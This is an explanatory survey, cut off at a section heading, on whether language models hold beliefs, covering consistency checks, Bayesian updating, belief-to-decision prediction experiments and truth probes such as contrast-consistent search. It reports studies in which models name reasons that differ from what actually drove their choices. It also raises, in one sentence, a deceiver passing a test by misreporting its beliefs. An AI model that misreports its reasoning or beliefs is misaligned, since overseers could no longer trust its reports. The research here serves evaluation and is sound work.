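*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes looking for inconsistencies between a model's answers when nobody can verify the answers. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup should give the team at least a 50 percent chance of getting past the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

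To compare gaps of different kinds, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treated a model's probabilities as prices in a market. A trader who moves a price from q to p collects log p − log q if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't. The inconsistency score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, that profit is

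−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With 0.60 and 0.55, the trader's best move is to reset the prices to about 0.526 and 0.474, which earns 0.023 whether or not it rains. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. This measure penalizes errors near 0 or 1 more heavily than the simple $0.15 loss does. For example, 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 0.10 more than 1, and 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.10 less, but the first pair scores 0.010 and the second 0.057.

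By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58 percent of negation checks and 56 percent of paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites. It failed only 27 percent of entailment checks, which are easier to pass because they require one number to be no larger than another, rather than equal to it.

### How coherent models are now

Probability checks can also test how a model updates on evidence. Suppose a model gives each of two hypotheses a probability of 0.5 and rates a new piece of evidence as four times as likely under the first as under the second. By Bayes's theorem, it should then raise the first to 0.8. If it gives 0.9, its probabilities are inconsistent, whichever hypothesis is true.

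In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models depart from Bayesian updating, which they call the information processing gap. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), Chen and colleagues compared each model's updated probabilities over four hypotheses with those implied by its own priors and likelihoods. Some ways of having a model take in evidence gave nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task the probabilities were for. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are faulty, so exact calculation from them reproduces the faults. If so, a model's more consistent answers may be less well informed.

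Older models had trouble with much simpler rules. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, wrote negated, narrower and broader versions of 517 uncertain claims, with help from GPT-4o. They tested six models on 400 of the claims and, to save money, GPT-4o on only 100. They averaged five answers to each question, so chance variation is unlikely to explain much of the result. In 59 percent of pairs, the probabilities GPT-4o gave to a claim and its negation added up to less than 90 percent or more than 110 percent. It rated the narrower claim as less likely than the original only 66 percent of the time, although Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. Such models may have had trouble with negation internally too, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for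 truth carried over reliably to negated statements only in more capable models.

The best current models are far more coherent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven on the law of total probability, which says that

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) + P(not Z) × P(X | not Z)

In one item, X is that a textile plant will close, and Z is that a newspaper reporting on the plant is careful. The newspaper's track record and the other reports imply a probability of 0.258 that it is careful. The plant then has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so

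P(X) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from those implied by their other answers by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Measured in log-odds, the average gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was about three times that of Opus. In every model, larger gaps also went with larger errors, so a tester who doesn't know the truth could use the gaps to find unreliable answers.

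Some questions came in three wordings, which helps separate random inconsistency from systematic inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, as they would if its answers were noisy reports of one coherent view. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, so averaging more answers wouldn't remove them.

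Noise can make coherent views look incoherent. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability of producing the reply. Suppose half of a model's replies come from a view that puts the chance of rain at 0.9, and half from one that puts it at 0.3. Each view is coherent, and so is their average. But a tester who asks once for the chance of rain and once for the chance of no rain could get 0.9 from the first view and 0.7 from the second, which add up to more than 1.

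### One conversation or several

Filbry and colleagues tried to build Dutch books against three models, using 30 scenarios about future events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they succeeded in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that keeps their answers consistent across conversations.

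If each instance is a separate believer, inconsistent answers from different instances are disagreements rather than incoherence. A bookmaker could also profit by taking bets from two people who disagree, without either being irrational.

Coherent answers within one conversation are also weaker evidence of belief than they look. Once the model has output 0.60 for rain, that number is in its context, so it can give a coherent probability of no rain by subtracting from 1, even if it picked 0.60 arbitrarily. Earlier answers do affect later ones. *From Drift to Coherence* found that when models answered the same question repeatedly in one context, the distribution of their answers shifted early on.

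The models that Potash tested couldn't see their earlier answers, but every prompt contained the same records, so separate instances could do the same calculation. Where the records stated every probability, all seven models had average gaps close to zero on the synthetic items. Agreement on items that described probabilities only in words, such as "usually", is better evidence of a shared view because each instance had to form its own numbers, but some of these items produced much larger gaps.

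### Why belief doesn't require consistency

People fail these checks too. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been a politically active student, most people rated it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, but nobody concluded from this that they had no beliefs about Linda. Smolin and Wilder add that people are imperfect at turning vague beliefs into exact numbers, and that the way they are asked can influence the number they give.

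A system can also judge its subject well and still be inconsistent. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human. When Fluri and colleagues rotated and reflected 200,000 positions in ways that make no difference to the game, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 20.2 percent of them.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a good argument that inconsistency is a defect. It applies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which implies that anyone whose probabilities break the rules of probability could switch to others that would be more accurate whatever happened. Accuracy here means a low Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities and the truth. Take the forecaster who gave 0.60 to rain and 0.55 to no rain. Switching to 0.525 and 0.475 would lower the total score from 0.4625 to 0.45125 if it rained, and from 0.5625 to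 0.55125 if it didn't. The paper argues that this reason to be coherent applies to language models as much as to people.

But this is an argument about which degrees of belief someone should have. A model that breaks the rules may have inconsistent beliefs rather than none. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) likewise allows that a decision maker could really hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent as probabilities, and partly for that reason it tests separately whether models' statements fit their actions. Still, if a model's answers about baking changed at random with every question, no belief about baking would explain them, and even a very charitable interpreter would have none to attribute.

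### Why consistency isn't enough

A model could answer every question about baking by predicting what a certain baker would say. If the baker is consistent and the predictions are accurate, the model will pass every consistency check. Accurate predictions would also reproduce any contradictions in the baker's answers, so perfect consistency may be slight evidence that the model is not simulating a real person.

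Developers can also produce consistency directly. Let F(x) be the fixed probability that a model gives to x, and have a program report this instead:

G(x) = ½[F(x) + 1 − F(not x)]

A simple program can adjust a model's probabilities for x and not x so that they always add up to 1, even if the model chose its original numbers at random. Paleka and colleagues built a more elaborate program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted the answers to remove arbitrage. It improved consistency on the checks they had built it around, but didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

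An even simpler forecaster gives every event a probability of 50 percent. Going by their formulas, it passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used, including paraphrase, negation and entailment. It fails the check on conditional probability,

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. This check was also a better guide to accuracy. Across the forecasters they tested, its arbitrage score had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The negation check had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

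Training can fix a failed check without fixing the underlying problem. Several methods now reduce the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one to raise a small model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50 percent. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what another method changes inside a model. When they trained Gemma 3 4B to fill in hidden words, it got 45 percent of reversed facts about fictional celebrities right, while ordinary training left accuracy near zero.

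The model's activations for the two directions were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't tell a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. If the method had taught the model a single fact it could use in either direction, the activations should have been closely related. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model had probably stored each direction as a separate entry, though their test could have missed a more complicated connection. A tester who saw only the answers might have credited the model with one belief instead of two separate associations.

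### Which checks discriminate

A check helps decide between two explanations only if they predict different results. The table shows what three explanations of the cake answers predict.

| Question | The model believes 350°F | It memorised "bake at 350°F" | It gives the answer the asker expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What temperature should I bake a cake at?", slightly reworded | 350°F | 350°F | 350°F |
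| "Is it false that cakes bake at 350°F?" | No | Could be either | No, if the asker thinks so |
| "My casserole needs 350°F. Can a cake share the oven?" | Yes | Could be either | Could be either, if the asker gives no hint |
| "It's 450°F for a cake, isn't it?" | No, 350°F | Probably 350°F | Yes |

Repeatedly rewording the first question doesn't change the odds between these explanations, as in the earlier example of a million paraphrases. The negation helps rule out memorisation but not deference. The casserole question helps rule out both because it doesn't resemble a recipe and the asker hasn't indicated which answer they expect. Entailment checks are therefore most useful when few documents mention the consequence and the asker is unlikely to have worked it out.

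By the same reasoning, the items that Potash used are good evidence against deference and stock phrases, since hardly anyone would expect the answer 0.307. They are less useful for distinguishing a model that believes something about the plant from one that has merely done the calculation. Here a specific error can be more informative than a correct answer. In one item, GLM 5.3 had a table of batteries from two production lines and had to estimate what proportion would keep their capacity if technicians charged them all quickly. The right answer was 0.275, and GLM's other answers implied exactly that. But its direct answer was 0.375, the proportion that kept their capacity among the batteries technicians had actually charged quickly (39 of 104), so it had apparently answered a different question.

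The model that simulates a baker would give the believer's answer to every question in the table, so none of them would expose it. A tester would need to ask about a subject on which the baker is wrong and the model has better information. More checks for logical consistency wouldn't help by themselves, because the baker's mistakes can be as consistent as her knowledge.

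## Predicting choices from an inferred belief

People attribute beliefs to one another largely to predict behavior. If a doctor thinks that a patient probably has kidney disease, we can expect her to recommend a test and turn down a bet that he is healthy. Smolin and Wilder applied this idea to language models. They inferred a degree of belief from some of a model's outputs about a case, then tried to predict its other outputs from that number alone. Their results are the strongest behavioral evidence so far for attributing beliefs to models, at least on the interpretationist view.

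### One number per case

In one set of cases, the language model reads a patient's profile, which gives details such as age, weight and smoking habits. It doesn't learn whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder assume that its outputs about each patient depend on a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief that the patient has the disease. They add three restrictions:

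- Once z is fixed, the outputs are independent of one another, so z has to account for everything that links them.
- When the prompt asks for a probability, the replies vary randomly around z.
- When the prompt asks for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient, the chance of "yes" rises with z.

Their formula for decisions can be written as

odds of "yes" = (odds of z / odds of t)^β

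where the odds of z are z/(1 − z), t is the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and β is a positive number that sets how sharply the choice changes around t. Suppose t is 0.2 and β is 3. A patient with a z of 0.3 then has an 83 percent chance of a "yes", and one with a z of 0.1 has an 8 percent chance.

Without restrictions like these, z could encode any behavior. Its digits could be thirteen ones and zeros, one for each of thirteen unrelated decisions. An observer who knew the code could read off every decision, but z would be a list of answers rather than a belief. The restrictions rule out this code because they require a higher z to make "yes" more likely for every decision. If the model answered "yes" exactly when z passed a fixed threshold for each decision, thirteen decisions could produce at most 14 of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible patterns of answers.

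Wilder argues that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could rationalize any behavior. Attributing beliefs therefore requires some standard of how a believer ought to act. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case a second hidden number and allowing more flexible curves, but neither change detectably improved the predictions.

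### The experiment

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. Besides the patients, they used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and descriptions of social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case they collected 16 outputs: one numerical probability, two judgments on five-point scales, and thirteen decisions.

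They estimated the thresholds and other settings from some of the cases and tested predictions on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, or inferred z from the decisions and predicted the judgments. They scored the predictions partly by concordance. For a screening decision, they paired each patient the model chose to screen with each patient it didn't, and concordance is the share of pairs in which the prediction was higher for the first patient. Guessing would score 0.5.

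Highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, though their choices still tended to follow z noisily. The strongest models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed value of z.

A single stated probability was nearly as useful as all the other outputs together. For the best models, it captured over 90 percent of their predictive performance above chance. For example, if the other outputs together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, then with chance at 0.50 the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93 percent.

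### The same decision in three wordings

Twelve of the thirteen decisions came in matched sets of three. With r equal to 2, the versions for a patient were roughly these:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient.

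All three call for the same threshold. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain from a bet at odds of r to 1 is

p × r − (1 − p)

which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). Odds of 2 to 1 therefore mean accepting when p is above one third. In the version about costs, not screening has an expected cost of p × r and screening has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the threshold is the same. Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent. A model that put a patient's risk at 25 percent should say no when r is 2 and yes for the other three values, in every wording.

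GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models Smolin and Wilder plotted, came closest to the correct thresholds. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could reflect risk aversion rather than the lack of a stable belief. A model might also treat riskier patients as riskier in every wording but be bad at converting that judgment into numbers. So they think even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

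That interpretation is generous, since it lets each wording have its own threshold. Smolin and Wilder also ran a stricter test in which they took t from the instructions and used the same settings for every wording. They fitted these settings on two wordings and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same across domains, and then across both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. This test is better evidence of belief than the main result, because we wouldn't expect a separate habit for each type of question to transfer from kidney patients to Werewolf.

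### How much instances share

The inferred belief could belong to the weights or to a single instance. To compare the two, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then sampled five probabilities from each reasoning text. With 30 cases, this gave 750 probabilities per model in each domain.

Answers that followed the same reasoning text were more alike. The text typically accounted for about half of the variation among answers about a single case. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from outputs that followed one reasoning text and used it to predict outputs that followed another. The predictions were better than chance but usually worse than when both sets of outputs followed the same text.

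Instances with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs about a case, but their reasoning can lead them to different conclusions. If one conversation ends with a risk estimate of 20 percent for a patient and another with 35 percent, the model as a whole may have no belief about that patient's risk more precise than that range. To predict the model's decisions in a particular conversation, an observer should ask for the probability in that conversation.

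### When stated confidence and action come apart

Other studies compare a model's stated probabilities with its actions directly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a model's stated probability includes all the information it uses to decide. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30 percent risk of an illness, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the illness in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and doesn't diagnose it in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. Its decisions reflect information about the patients that its stated probabilities leave out.

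The study looked for this pattern in four medical tasks, using DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. The pattern appeared in all sixteen combinations, but the size of the discrepancy varied. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's real condition by an average of 15 percent for Llama, but only about 5 percent for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The stated probability was therefore a good but incomplete summary for the stronger models.

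Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger gaps in seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models for the probability of future events, then showed them prices from a prediction market and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model bet on the side its stated confidence implied at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side. Most of the models bet correctly on a fair coin, so they could do the task in a simple case.

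Some of these errors may reflect confusion about betting. If a model thinks an event is 60 percent likely and the market says 80 percent, it should bet against the event, even though it expects the event to happen. A model that backed the likelier outcome would get this wrong, and the fair coin wouldn't reveal the mistake because neither outcome is likelier. The bets also agreed well with one another when the researchers changed how the models should value money. So the models may have had fairly stable views that the researchers' questions about confidence failed to measure. Pal and colleagues find this plausible, but think fragile behavior is probably also part of the explanation.

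Similar but milder problems appeared in two other settings. Models were only moderately more likely to use a search tool when they were less confident, and only moderately more likely to stand by an answer when they were more confident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. Good calibration didn't reliably make a model's actions match its confidence. The average correlation between the two across the experiments was 0.17.

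Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models decline to answer difficult questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining earned nothing. A model with confidence c should therefore answer only if

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91 percent confident. But the models answered almost every question, even when the penalty reached 100. On one set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67 percent, and its decisions followed the rule only 26 percent of the time. When Wang and colleagues had a program apply the rule to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, the model's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

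The stated confidence was evidently informative, but the model didn't act on it. The model may still have held the belief. Developers often train models to attempt every question, and a model that prioritized answering over earning points would behave the same way.

### Predicting a choice but not the reason for it

A model's choices can also be predictable when its explanations for them are unreliable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither drug was better on all four. The models had to choose the drug that would most improve patients' health over five years and name the attribute that mattered most.

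For each of eight model settings, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula that gave every attribute a weight. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two drugs on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 0.8. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels worse on safety, efficacy contributes 2 in its favor and safety contributes 1.6 against it. If the other attributes are equal, the formula predicts that the model will choose A, with efficacy as the deciding attribute.

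Across drugs, public policies and software, the formula correctly predicted 80.4 percent of choices in new cases. Adding up the ratings would have predicted 69.2 percent, and counting the attributes on which each option was better, 63.4 percent. But the attribute the model named matched the one the formula identified only 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for picking one of the four at random.

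Some of the mismatches were close calls. In a related comparison, disagreement was 42.0 percent in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed the most similar amounts, and 11.0 percent in the quarter where one was most clearly ahead. In other cases, the model seems to have named the wrong attribute. In 314 cases of disagreement, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. Removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the choice 59.2 percent of the time, while removing the one the model had named changed it 36.0 percent of the time.

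Freedman and Toni call the pattern "superficial belief", meaning that the models act as if guided by priorities they can only partly report. Because the prompt fixed the goal, the weights may reflect beliefs about which attributes improve health, but they could also partly reflect a preference for safety for its own sake. The models were also fairly small. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about self-reports, that models can describe complex processes behind their decisions. The researchers fine-tuned models to give attributes particular weights, estimated the weights from thousands of choices, and compared these estimates with the weights the models reported.

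An observer should therefore trust a model's stated reasons less than its stated probabilities. If a model outputs a 25 percent risk for a patient, with his age as the stated reason, the figure may be a good guide to what the model will recommend even if his age had little effect on the figure.

### What successful prediction supports

Smolin and Wilder's results make it unlikely that capable models answer such questions at random or with a separate habit for each wording. For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that the models have beliefs about the patients, because attributing those beliefs predicts what the models will do. A representationalist can take the same results as a reason to look for an inner state that corresponds to z. But Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

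A hospital's risk calculator for kidney disease could add up points for age and blood pressure, report a probability, and recommend screening above any threshold the doctor chose. It would fit the formula for z extremely well, yet few people would say that it had beliefs about kidneys. A language model differs from the calculator mainly in its range, since it reads ordinary prose, follows thresholds described in several ways, and can answer questions about werewolves as well as patients. This breadth makes belief a more useful description of the model than of the calculator, but the fit to z doesn't measure breadth.

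Accurate predictions also don't show what the belief is about. A model could predict what a typical doctor would say about each patient, like the model that passes consistency checks by simulating a baker, and the inferred z would fit its decisions just as well. The experiment doesn't test for deference either, because none of the kidney prompts suggests an answer.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proves that if a model's decisions add no information beyond its stated probabilities and shift with them in the right way, the model behaves exactly like some approximately rational agent who really holds those probabilities. No further test of the same data could tell the two apart. But a sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass this test by misreporting its beliefs and choosing its actions to match. The paper therefore describes passing as closer to a failure to disprove the stated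 belief than to proof that the model holds it.

### One decision at a time

In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, each prompt described the whole case and asked the model to reason before giving one answer. The model could calculate a risk of 25 percent, compare it with the threshold, and never use the figure again. A doctor who believed that a patient had a 25 percent risk might order a blood test, revise her estimate after seeing the result, and remember the new estimate at the next appointment. A model could do well on all 16 outputs without being able to do any of these things.

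Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to fail to use what it has worked out. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key and unlock a door. In three failures the paper describes, the model chose to move in a direction that it correctly reported as blocked when asked separately.

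Okcu and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its activations, and its preferences from its moves. They then calculated each move's loss, meaning how much worse it was than the best available move given those beliefs and preferences. Reasoning before the move reduced the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268, although the estimated beliefs became less precise. This suggests that reasoning helped the model act on information it already had. However, the estimated preferences predicted only 45 percent of moves in new cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. Part of the remaining loss may therefore come from errors in those estimates.

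Even this was a limited test of lasting belief, because the model saw the whole maze at every step and didn't need to remember anything. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that, in tasks where earlier steps do matter, several frontier models became more overconfident about succeeding as they worked. The probability a model states at the start may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do later in the task.

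## Looking for belief inside the model with probes

In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its activations instead of asking it. This method has a similar problem to asking, because many properties of a sentence can fit the same activations, just as many explanations can fit the same answers.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for truth, researchers run a model on statements they have labeled true or false. They record the activations at one layer, or stage of processing, usually at the last token, because only that position has received information from the whole statement. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers per statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard formula for turning the list into a probability:

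P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here μ is the average of h over the training statements, and w is a list of 4,096 weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts w until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. If true and false statements separate along w, researchers call w a truth direction.

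Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on 1,116 statements about cities and tested it on 478 others. The separate test is essential because a probe with more weights than training statements could almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if those labels were random.

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the concordance that Smolin and Wilder used for decisions, applied here to pairs of one true and one false statement. It runs from 0, for a probe that always ranks the false statement above the true one, to 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

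A probe could in principle score highly by learning the task itself, without relying on anything the model learned. Bao and colleagues checked this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals. With the real weights, all four scored 1.

### Information that is present and information the model uses

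A good score shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the difference with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing every tip. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't what he believes, and he keeps buying the wrong stocks. A probe is like the nephew, because it is trained to get the right answer from any information in the activations that helps.

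Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four standards for belief representations, cite Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for a state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the state must be able to be wrong. The last condition matters because beliefs can be false. If training really made a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F, a probe for belief should mark "cakes bake at 350°F" as false. A probe that still marked it as true would be measuring something other than the model's belief.

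Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing activations and watching the output. To find where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, first gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended by asking whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false. Then they copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far the model's answer moved toward "TRUE". One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement, where the model could have combined the city with the country.

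Next they computed a direction by subtracting the average activations of false statements from those of true ones. They added this difference to the activations of other false statements, and measured the effect as

(D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". If D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the edit raises it from −0.8 to 0.56, the effect is 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labeled false statements as true with as much confidence as it had in real truths.

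A direction computed from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on statements about Spanish words, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97. A direction trained by the logistic method above classified the same statements about equally well, but its effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. Two probes can therefore be equally good at classifying statements as true or false while differing greatly in how much they affect the model's behavior.

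This is good evidence that the model uses something along the direction, but that something may not be truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction by comparing likely and unlikely final words in text unrelated to facts. This direction predicted truth poorly across their tests, yet its effects on the Spanish statements were 0.70 and 0.54. They suggest this may be because true statements about Spanish words were also much more probable as text.

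In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added a control for side effects. They stopped a statement just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations each way along a direction. They compared how much this changed the probability of the correct ending with how much it changed that of a random ending of the same length. A shift that merely disturbed the model would tend to change both probabilities. Across 16 models, the standardized difference was 0.155 for directions found by subtracting averages and 0.439 for directions from their own, more elaborate probe.

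### Contrast-consistent search

Probes trained on labels can learn only from questions that people can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method meant to use logic instead of labels.

It starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe assigns each text a probability of being true, p(x⁺) for "Yes" and p(x⁻) for "No". Exactly one of the answers is correct, so p(x⁺) should equal 1 − p(x⁻), and the first part of the loss penalizes any gap:

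[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

A probe could make this zero by answering 0.5 to everything. The second part therefore penalizes the smaller of the two probabilities, which should be close to zero if the probe is confident:

min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Training looks for the direction that minimizes the sum of the two parts over all the questions. The table gives the loss for a single question.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
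|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a low loss, but swapping the numbers would give the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues labeled the ends in whichever way gave the higher accuracy. To keep the probe from just detecting which text ended in "Yes", they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No".

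Averaged over five older models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own outputs and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, as one would expect if the model still had the right answers and was only imitating the errors in its prompt.

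### Other features that satisfy the same logic

The method depends on the assumption that few features of a model's activations other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has some feature, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. Set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency term is then

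[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0

and the confidence term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. So a probe that sorts questions by their number of letters can achieve a perfect loss.

The proof shows that such probes exist mathematically, but not that a linear probe could express them all or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on movie reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, were no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

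A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone copies. The probes learned to predict what Alice thought of the movie instead of what the review said. In a third experiment, Alice disliked capitalism, so she gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the probes predicted the answer she would have given to the final question. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

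Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe in the movie experiment may have tracked Alice's opinion, or may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Either way, it had not found the model's view of the review.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure without adding any distraction. They used plain statements and their negations, and at one layer of LLaMA 30B the probe's loss fell to 0.003 but its accuracy was only 57 percent. The probe gave an average probability of 0.990 to sentences without a negation and 0.012 to sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though subtracting averages was supposed to prevent this. They also point out that the confidence term is lower for extreme numbers, whatever the model's own confidence. Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while answers of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss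 of 0.0001, so the probe's output isn't a degree of belief.

Adding more rules of logic would exclude the letter count and the bananas. But Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to also represent what other people believe, since this helps predict what those people write. A consistent person's opinions would satisfy the extra rules too, just as the simulated baker passes every consistency check.

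### The dispute over negation

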